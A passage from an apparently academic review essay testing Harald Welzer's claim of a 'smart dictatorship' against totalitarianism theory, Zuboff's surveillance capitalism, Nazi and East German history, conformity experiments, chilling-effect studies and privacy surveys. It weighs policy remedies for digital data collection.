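The state's monopoly on weapons, the one feature that is fully met, counts for very little, since Friedrich and Brzezinski themselves pointed out that constitutional states have it too. Control of communication matters more. In *Autoritarismus* (2026), an issue of APuZ, the magazine of Germany's federal agency for civic education, the political scientist Seraphine Maerz writes of "tech autocracy", in which billionaires control the economic, technical and communicative foundations of public life. Their control would come much closer to what Friedrich and Brzezinski had in mind if the billionaires all served one government.

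State surveillance does not meet the terror criterion, even in part, because an agency that reads people's emails does not terrorise them by doing so. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed large technology companies cooperating with American intelligence services, and Beckedahl (2026) recalls that German outrage lasted about two weeks. Friedrich loosened the criterion over time. Pyta notes that he spoke of "terroristic police control" in 1953 and more generally of a system of terror in 1965, when he also allowed for terror that was psychic and not physical. Even the looser version does not cover the online shaming of someone like Justine Sacco, because Friedrich still expected the party and the secret police to be behind the terror.

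Friedrich and Brzezinski's list, probably the most widely used definition of totalitarianism, does not mention privacy, which Welzer considers central. He can fairly object that they compiled the list from regimes they already knew, so it will miss any new kind. But if what Welzer describes is a new kind, "totalitarian" may be the wrong name for it.

### Zuboff's objection

Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar of business and technology, makes this case in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She criticizes the companies, but objects to calling their power totalitarian because she thinks it is as unprecedented as totalitarianism once was. People called the first cars "horseless carriages" because they could only understand them through something familiar. She thinks people who talk of digital totalitarianism make the same mistake and prepare for the wrong danger.

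Zuboff argues that using a search engine or a phone produces more data about behaviour than the service needs. Companies turn this surplus into predictions of what people will do next and sell the predictions to other businesses. Since the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, the companies then begin to steer people. One of her examples is *Pokémon Go*, a 2016 game in which players hunted imaginary creatures through real streets. The players thought they were only playing, but businesses were paying to have the game bring them to their doors.

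She calls this "instrumentarian" power. Totalitarian rulers used violence and wanted people to believe and love as well as obey. Instrumentarian power works through tools for changing behaviour, regardless of what anyone believes. The company doesn't care whether a player is a communist or a Catholic, happy or in despair, as long as he walks to the restaurant and leaves data on the way. Totalitarianism was a political project that used the state, while instrumentarian power is a commercial project that seeks certainty about behaviour for profit.

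If Zuboff is right, Welzer's comparison has a problem beyond whether "totalitarian" is the right word. He explained the perpetrators' actions by what seemed right to them, but instrumentarian power works whether or not people think what they are doing is right. It can lead a game's player to a restaurant without changing the player's morality.

Zuboff's claim that companies are indifferent to what their users believe now holds up less well than the rest of her argument. It was true of companies whose owners wanted only revenue. In a review of the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's book *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, Mokre points out that Elon Musk keeps stressing his own role in setting the politics of Grok, his company's chatbot. In 2025, after an update meant to make it less "politically correct", Grok spread antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler".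 An owner who adjusts a chatbot's politics evidently cares what its users believe. He still cannot punish them for believing something else, so Zuboff's distinction still holds, but it depends on who owns the company and what the owner wants.

### Consent and terror in Nazi Germany

Welzer's historical premise needs testing too. Historians have found that the regime left Germans more private life than Robert Ley, head of the Nazi labour organisation, claimed in his boast that "in Germany the only private person left is someone who is asleep." Bajohr writes in *Gesellschaft in Diktaturen* that the regime tolerated private life and even expressly supported it, partly to set itself apart from the "soulless collectivism" it attributed to the Bolsheviks. Diaries of the period show a great variety of opinion behind the outward unity. If so, Nazi Germany committed its crimes without abolishing privacy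 for most Germans.

The premise can be defended in a weaker form, that the Nazis destroyed the right to privacy. In February 1933 the regime suspended the constitutional protection of the home, the post and the telephone, and never restored it. Most Germans kept a private life in practice, but the regime could take it away, and Jews soon lost theirs altogether. Digital companies have tended to leave their users' legal rights to privacy in place while taking away much of their privacy in practice.

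Evidence of popular support may seem to support Welzer better. In *Backing Hitler* (2001), the historian Robert Gellately showed that German newspapers reported quite openly on the concentration camps and on police measures against criminals, communists and other outsiders. The regime expected these reports to be popular, and on the whole they were. Gellately had earlier written of "self-policing" because the Gestapo depended so much on denunciations, and some historians now speak of a dictatorship by consent.

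Bajohr thinks this line of research went too far, leaving out coercion almost entirely and making denunciation look like a form of democratic participation. The public supplied information, but the regime decided whom to use it against. Someone who reported a Jew for some supposed offence usually found a willing listener, while someone who reported stormtroopers for attacking Jews quickly came under suspicion as a "friend of the Jews".

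Consent and terror therefore existed together, though largely among different people. In 1933 the regime locked up tens of thousands of communists and Social Democrats, and afterwards its violence hit Jews, Roma, homosexuals and people it called "asocial" far harder than the obedient majority. Some of the majority's consent came from profit. Bajohr notes that nobody had to be an antisemite to take part in the forced sale of Jewish property, because personal or professional advantage was enough. After 1933 the regime's organised opponents were in camps, in exile or silent, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining support was freely given.

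So wide participation in Nazi Germany doesn't support the idea of totalitarianism without terror, because people were taking part in the terror itself. Pyta's survey of Holocaust research also supports this conclusion. He argues that the older theory of totalitarian power as a top-down chain of command needs correcting, because so many perpetrators acted on their own initiative. This correction changes the account of who applied the terror but doesn't remove terror from it, as Welzer, who wrote *Täter*, knew well.

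This history does support Welzer in one respect. A German in 1937 who belonged to the majority and kept out of politics could truthfully have said that he lived without fear, so most smartphone users' feeling free proves little about how a system treats a minority. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused some 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring system had treated foreign nationality as grounds for suspicion. Many were ruined while most of the country noticed nothing. But journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021, which is the kind of accountability that a totalitarian system makes impossible.

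East Germany would have been a better historical test for Welzer. By the 1970s its rulers had largely given up open terror. The Stasi, which had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of some 16 million, preferred to wear opponents down by spreading rumours and damaging their careers and friendships. This was extensive control with little visible violence, and historians still argue about whether to call it totalitarian. But it still relied on prisons and on border guards who shot people. In the autumn of 1989 it became clear that the state would not fire on the crowds in Leipzig, and within weeks its control had collapsed. The Stasi's files were as complete as ever, but surveillance had kept people in line only as long as they believed that force would follow.

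### How readers received the book

Hesse simply adopts Welzer's thesis. Ecker's review is mostly critical, but she finds his warnings about the security gaps in ordinary phones and cameras useful and accepts that technology has given public shaming a new dimension. Her main complaint is that he condemns the digital world on the principle that "analogue is good, digital is bad". She points out that self-help groups with widely scattered members depend on the networks he attacks, and that his own book is sold on Amazon. She also corrects his claim that data stay on the internet forever, noting that researchers often find that data have disappeared.

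Neither of them accuses Welzer of trivialising Nazi crimes, which is the objection one might have expected first.

Ecker also makes a point that supports Welzer's argument better than his own comparison does. She writes that no law in Austria obliges anyone to own a computer or phone, but people increasingly can't manage without one, and banks charge high fees to customers who want to do things the old way. This is pressure without terror, though people don't really consent to it either. It is more like dependence on a monopoly than life under a dictatorship, but it weakens the defence that everybody is free to decline.

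### Named actors

Welzer saw the danger in a gradual change that nobody in particular had ordered, while more recent writers point to specific people. Fuchs (2026) lists Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company among the guests at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and reports that some observers saw the scene as a merger of digital capital with the new government's nationalism.

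Mühlhoff calls the danger fascism. In Mokre's summary of Mühlhoff's 2025 book, fascism is opposed to democracy, ready for violence, and inclined to use technology as an instrument of power. Mühlhoff connects the AI industry to the Trump government through investors such as Musk and Peter Thiel, and through futurist ideologies whose followers hope that technology will redeem humanity and regard democracy as an obstacle. He also examines how offices make decisions. An official who wants to stop someone's unemployment benefit has to examine that person's legal claim, and the decision can be appealed. An algorithm places what Mühlhoff calls a bet on the case, based on how similar people behaved in the past.

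Mühlhoff differs most clearly from Welzer in keeping violence in his definition of fascism. They differ less in whom they name. According to Hesse, Welzer had already devoted several pages to Thiel in 2016, citing Thiel's remark that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Welzer treated Thiel as an example of a trend, while Mühlhoff treats him as one of the people causing it. Mokre objects that Mühlhoff's three marks of fascism are too broad, because democratic governments also use technology to enforce their power, and because fascist violence is hard to distinguish from state violence once fascists run the state. Mühlhoff ends by describing fascism as a disposition of character, whereas Welzer concluded in *Täter* that the killers' characters explained very little.

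Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026), in *The Open Future and its Enemies*, come closest to Welzer. They warn of an "AI dictatorship", which they say requires only an alliance of extremely rich companies with extremely powerful states, not superintelligence. Its power would come from personal data, which the allies could use to predict and manipulate behaviour. Manipulation could first supplement violence and then, "if possible", replace it. This is Welzer's idea of control without terror, but presented as a forecast and with a state at the centre.

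The forecast may be wrong even where conditions favour it. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report that recorded dissent in China kept rising as digital control deepened. Better recording could explain part of the rise. But the Chinese government, which has more data and fewer legal limits than any western company, has not manipulated its citizens into silence and continues to arrest them.

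The Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), which advises the German government and parliament on foreign policy, describes a more ordinary bargain. In *Technologiepolitik unter Trump II*, Voelsen (2025) writes that Trump's policy offers the companies deregulation and a stronger market position, and that it threatens democratic structures in Europe. In return, according to the paper, Trump gets the cooperation of an industry that could have become a source of resistance at home and that underpins American power abroad. For Europeans, this danger comes from another country's government, whereas Welzer expected his to grow unnoticed within each democracy. Either party can also break a bargain, which is not true of a shift in what people consider normal.

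In October 2026, Voelsen and Schade returned to the subject in *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie*, warning that AI threatened to promote "digital authoritarianism". In the usage that the political scientist Juan Linz established, authoritarian rulers tolerate some pluralism, have no all-embracing ideology and are content if people stay out of politics, while totalitarian rulers want enthusiasm. Welzer's users, who give up their data for convenience and don't much care, would suit an authoritarian government better than a totalitarian one.

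The pace also differs. Johannes Gerschewski, another contributor to the APuZ issue, writes that democracies usually slide into authoritarianism slowly, but that the United States has been dismantling its democracy at unparalleled speed. He adds that some observers already classify the country as authoritarian. Welzer's idea of shifting baselines is much less useful for explaining a change that is in the news every day.

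## Does perpetrator psychology explain how people behave under digital observation?

*Täter* explains how men came to do something they had grown up regarding as a crime. Someone who gives a weather app her location has no scruple to overcome, so a theory of how people overcome scruples explains little about digital behavior.

A parent who refuses to join the class chat also faces a different kind of pressure from the policemen. They acted on a state's authority and belonged to a closed unit, where a man who refused to shoot had to go on living among those who had done it. The parent may have the inconvenience of missing the date of the school trip, but her family and friends think no less of her.

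Users sometimes give away other people's data for very little. The economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker (2017) asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses. Students who were promised a free pizza were less likely to protect their friends by giving false addresses, even if they had said that they valued privacy. The small reward explains this carelessness well enough.

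Online shaming is the closest match, because a group punishes an outsider and each member can see the others joining in. But it lacks the loyalty that Welzer saw among Trapp's men. Most of Justine Sacco's pursuers were strangers to one another and could have stayed out without anybody noticing.

Welzer admitted that he could not explain psychologically why people would want total tutelage, which leaves a large gap in his theory of why they submit to it. In the same Hundertvierzehn interview, he suggested that users who defend their devices against critics are identifying with the aggressor, a psychoanalytic idea about victims who side with whoever threatens them. A simpler explanation seems to be that people dislike being told their habits are stupid.

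### Conformity in the laboratory

The more general claim that people adjust to those around them has much better support. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and in certain rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. About three quarters of his 123 subjects went along with it at least once, but overall the subjects did so in only 36.8 per cent of these rounds.

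Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each sat in a row with five confederates, who gave a wrong answer in six of the ten rounds. The subjects followed them 33 per cent of the time. In a second group, which earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer, the figure fell to 25 per cent. So some people in the unpaid group had probably seen the right answer and gone along with the others because a wrong answer cost them no money.

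The same subjects then answered five political questions aloud. When the confederates favoured more liberties for Swiss citizens, 81 per cent of the subjects did too, but only 33 per cent were in favour when the confederates said no. Across the five questions the gap averaged 38 percentage points. Because nobody answered alone, the experiment can't show how many people each majority swayed. Franzen and Mader also concede that the questions were mild and that their subjects may rarely have thought about them.

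Welzer and Pauen drew on their own research for *Autonomie*. A brochure from KWI Essen, a humanities research institute, lists a project called "Autonomy: Latitudes of the Self", led by Welzer, with Pauen and the Oldenburg researcher Christoph Herrmann as partners. Two brain studies by Herrmann's group were probably part of this project, judging by his role in it and the studies' subject.

In the earlier study, *EEG reveals an early influence of social conformity on visual processing*, Trautmann-Lengsfeld and Herrmann (2013) measured electrical activity in the brain while people judged images under group pressure. When people adopted the group's wrong answer, an early visual response was weaker than usual. Because this response comes about a tenth of a second after an image appears, before any conscious decision, the result suggests that the group affected what people saw as well as what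 they said.

The follow-up, *Virtually simulated social pressure influences early visual processing*, compared ten highly autonomous people with ten less autonomous ones. The less autonomous people adopted the wrong answer in 42 per cent of trials and the more autonomous in 30 per cent. Only the less autonomous showed the early effect on vision. With so few participants, one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference. The autonomous group still conformed about as often as the ordinary students in Bern, so this sort of autonomy doesn't protect people much against conformity. Franzen and Mader, with ten times as many subjects, found that neither intelligence nor self-esteem clearly predicted who would give in. Of the traits they measured, only openness to experience was convincingly linked to resistance.

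In *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, Capuano and Chekroun (2024) covered 48 publications since 2004 and concluded that people conform online at rates similar to those in Asch's laboratory. However, two of the experiments they describe found clearly less conformity through a computer than face to face. In another, students discussed torture in an online chat, and 80 per cent expressed less opposition to it than they had beforehand. Those with a strong moral conviction about torture conformed less, both in public and in private. This fits poorly with Neitzel and Welzer's view that convictions played a small part in what soldiers did.

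Asch-type experiments are artificial. As *Fatigued individuals show increased conformity in virtual meetings* notes, people in organisations are unlikely to discuss the length of lines with a group of strangers. The paper also uses an old distinction between conforming to meet others' expectations and conforming because one takes what others do as information about what is right. Trapp's men had both reasons to conform. Both are much weaker for a person deciding about her phone settings, because she usually decides alone and can't see what her neighbours chose. She can see that they all use the same messaging service, but she may join it only to reach them.

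### Being watched

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court connected observation with conformity long before Welzer did. In its 1983 census ruling, the court reasoned that people who are unsure whether someone is recording their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention. Lawyers call this a chilling effect: people hold back from lawful speech or reading because they think they are being watched.

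The Canadian legal scholar Jon Penney looked for such an effect on Wikipedia after Edward Snowden's revelations of June 2013. In a 2016 article, he examined monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 entries on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He chose the entries with the help of a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views dropped suddenly by 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation. They had been rising before June 2013 and declined afterwards.

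The timing fits a chilling effect, but the Boston Marathon bombing two months before the revelations is another possible explanation. If the attack sent readers to articles about terrorism, some of the later fall was only a return to normal. Penney compared these articles with entries on other subjects, which helps to rule out a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic but not a loss of interest in terrorism. A study of Google searches by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker makes his interpretation more likely. They had people rate 282 search terms for sensitivity, and found that after June 2013 users in eleven countries searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the American government.

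An experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) comes closer to Welzer's concern. She showed 255 participants a Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, after reminding some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they thought most Americans disagreed with them. This effect occurred mainly in those who considered the surveillance justified. They resemble the people Welzer worries about, who see no harm in surveillance and adjust to it anyway. But Stoycheff measured what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they would have done.

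Some of the evidence on observation has not held up. In 2006 researchers in Newcastle reported that their colleagues paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box for coffee when a picture of eyes hung above it. Two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues in 2017 found that such pictures do not make people more generous. This suggests that merely feeling watched has little effect unless someone might act on what they see. It doesn't refute the work on surveillance, where an observer could report people to the police.

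Welzer had a little evidence of his own from interviews he and his colleagues conducted with employees about working from home during the pandemic. He told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that surveillance had hardly come up. At most, people felt they were working more because somebody could somehow observe it. He called this a mild form, and said that people get used to such an arrangement, come to think it normal and look for ways to benefit from it.

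In his book *Chilling Effects* (2025), Penney argues that the law wrongly treats chilling effects as fear of punishment. He thinks people who feel watched and are unsure what is allowed do what they believe others expect. This is close to Welzer's account of the men looking along the line on the morning of the first massacre, and it is the best support for applying Welzer's psychology to digital life.

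The chilling effect also creates a difficulty for Welzer, because people who feel watched read less, say less and disclose less, while the users in *Die smarte Diktatur* tell companies nearly everything. Perhaps the same person avoids an article on car bombs but happily uploads her heart rate because she can imagine only the article getting her into trouble. If so, people are roughly judging the risk, and the fear that keeps them away from the article can't explain why they comply with fitness trackers.

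### Resignation or changed norms

If Welzer is right that the baseline has shifted, concern about privacy should fade as surveillance grows. In American polls by Harris, the share of people worried about threats to their privacy instead rose at first, from 64 per cent in 1978 to 79 per cent in 1990. More recent Pew Research Center surveys also show no decline.

| Share of American adults who | 2019 | 2023 |
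|---|---|---|
| Are concerned about how companies use their data | 79% | 81% |
| Are concerned about how the government uses their data | 64% | 71% |
| Feel they have little or no control over what companies collect | 81% | 73% |

European figures fit Welzer's argument better. In European Union surveys, the share of people concerned about their incomplete control over the information they provide online fell from about 67 per cent in 2015 to 62 per cent in 2019. The fall is small, and the EU's data protection regulation took effect between the two surveys, so some people may have worried less because they had better protection. Slightly different groups also answered the question in each survey.

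A deeper problem with using such surveys against Welzer is that people may judge how worried they are by a standard that has shifted over time. Someone who was "somewhat concerned" about loyalty cards in 1995 and is "somewhat concerned" about facial recognition today has given the same answer by a very different standard. Researchers could detect this shift only by repeating a question about the same practice for decades.

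Another way to test Welzer's claim is to compare generations, since young people who never knew the older norm should care less about privacy. In 2010 Chris Hoofnagle and colleagues found that Americans aged 18 to 24 mostly agreed with their elders about privacy. That counts against Welzer, but those young adults had grown up before the smartphone.

The communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offer a different explanation, which they call digital resignation. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 American internet users by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, 58 per cent agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept that they had little. People who knew more about what marketers do were more likely to be resigned. In 2019 Draper and Turow argued that companies encourage this feeling, for instance with privacy policies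 full of jargon, because customers don't resist when they think it is pointless.

Welzer, by contrast, had concluded that people don't care. The two explanations predict different behaviour once refusing becomes easy. Resigned people would refuse at once, because they already wanted to, while people whose norms have changed would have no reason to refuse.

Apple in effect ran this test in April 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Estimates of how many agreed vary, but most users refused. Refusing took only a tap, so it doesn't show that they felt strongly about tracking, but it does show that years of being tracked had not made them think it was fine.

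Resignation can also explain why employees object to monitoring from an employer that they would accept from a platform. Welzer pointed out that employees can see who has power over them. They also have somewhere to complain. Stefan Brink told him that staff send the data protection authority ready-made documentation of their employers' practices, and that works councils are beginning to negotiate agreements that forbid such monitoring.

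For most users, then, resignation seems a better explanation than a shift in norms. A resigned user still holds the old norm but has stopped expecting anyone to respect it. The perpetrators in *Täter*, by contrast, thought that what they were doing was right, or at least necessary. The resigned user is less like the men who shot than like people who disliked the regime and kept quiet, although she has far less to fear than they did.

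### Achtelik's objections and Welzer's remedies

The journalist Achtelik (2016), in *Autonomie als Eigenschaft?*, a review for a magazine on genetics and society, objects that Pauen and Welzer never explain how a person can tell whether her own choice is autonomous or conforming, and says a defence of autonomy would need to start there. She also objects that their closing rules for defending autonomy address only the individual, when the conditions need to change.

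Achtelik's example is *social freezing*, in which women store their eggs to have children later. Pauen and Welzer treat this as plainly conforming behaviour. Achtelik agrees that such techniques slowly change social standards, but objects that they ignore decades of feminist debate about how wishes, fears and expectations mix in such decisions. A woman may freeze her eggs because she is yielding to her employer's timetable or because she hasn't met anyone she wants children with, and an observer can't tell which from the act alone.

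Pauen and Welzer admit the difficulty in their introduction. The experiments by Herrmann's group add to it, because if other people can influence what someone sees within a tenth of a second, introspection won't reveal the influence. The first objection is therefore sound, but it matters less than Achtelik thinks, because one can protect the conditions for autonomy without being able to recognise an autonomous choice. A secret ballot, for example, protects voters from pressure without anyone having to work out which of them would have given in. The research in Capuano and Chekroun's review supports this approach, since several experiments found less conformity when people answered in private.

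Her second objection is therefore the more important one. It seems to conflict with the blurb on BookBeat's *Autonomie* page, which says the book will show that effective counter-strategies can exist only at the social level. The blurb is advertising, but both descriptions could be accurate if the book analyses the problem socially and then advises individuals.

One of the book's own cases shows how the two levels connect. The sample pages on Onleihe (2016), a library lending service, describe how Heini Staudinger, an Austrian shoe manufacturer, borrowed money from his customers at four per cent to build a warehouse. The financial regulator called this illegal banking and threatened him with prison. Staudinger replied that he would gladly go, because he would finally have time to read. He lost in court, but his stubbornness mattered because other people took it up. They protested and petitioned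 for a change in the law, and in 2015 Austria passed a law that made such financing easier.

Welzer's early remedies for digital life mostly lack this second step. In the Hundertvierzehn interview he recommended paying in cash and refusing to use the services. He pointed out that many people had died resisting earlier dictatorships, whereas most people now find the very idea of doing without a device ridiculous. He also expected that within a few years people would have no choice but to pay electronically. If he was right, individuals who choose to pay in cash won't keep it available, but a law requiring shops to accept it might. Asked about organising majorities, he called it one of the hardest things in the world and said that getting people to think would be a start. Achtelik's objection holds against these remedies, and the research on resignation strengthens it, because people who already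 believe that resistance is useless are unlikely to go to extra trouble to resist.

By 2021 Welzer had changed his approach. He told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that data should belong only to the person they come from, which would make a great many business models impossible. Trustees could manage data that serve a public interest, for example in health research. He said the matter could not be left to people's own behaviour and needed political and legal regulation. Achtelik's complaint, at least in its original form, does not apply to this proposal.

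Ownership still relies heavily on the individual. Owners can sell their data, and poorer people would be under more pressure to do so. When someone in the audience asked about this, Welzer replied impatiently that the social question always comes up just when somebody wants to change something. But he doubted that data should be tradable at all, and compared data to air. If nobody may sell data, "ownership" is a confusing word for what he wants, which is closer to a ban on private appropriation.

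Even a ban on selling data would not stop companies from using it to make predictions about other people. The review essay *Perspektiven zur (Neu-)Bestimmung soziodigitaler Autonomie und Privatheit* (Uhlmann, 2025) presents Rainer Mühlhoff's argument that companies can use the likes and group memberships of willing users to learn which patterns go with a certain age, income or sexual orientation, and then apply those patterns to everyone else. Much of this works with anonymous data, which the law regulates poorly. A woman who guards her own information may still be refused something because of what people like her have disclosed. Mühlhoff therefore wants stronger rights against discrimination and associations that represent those affected.

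Uhlmann also reports Philipp Siedenburg and Tim Raupach's observation that algorithmic classification can lead to discrimination that people can't escape even by adapting. Someone whom a scoring system has put in the wrong group may not know that the group exists. In *Täter*, by contrast, a policeman who joined in the shooting kept his place among his comrades.
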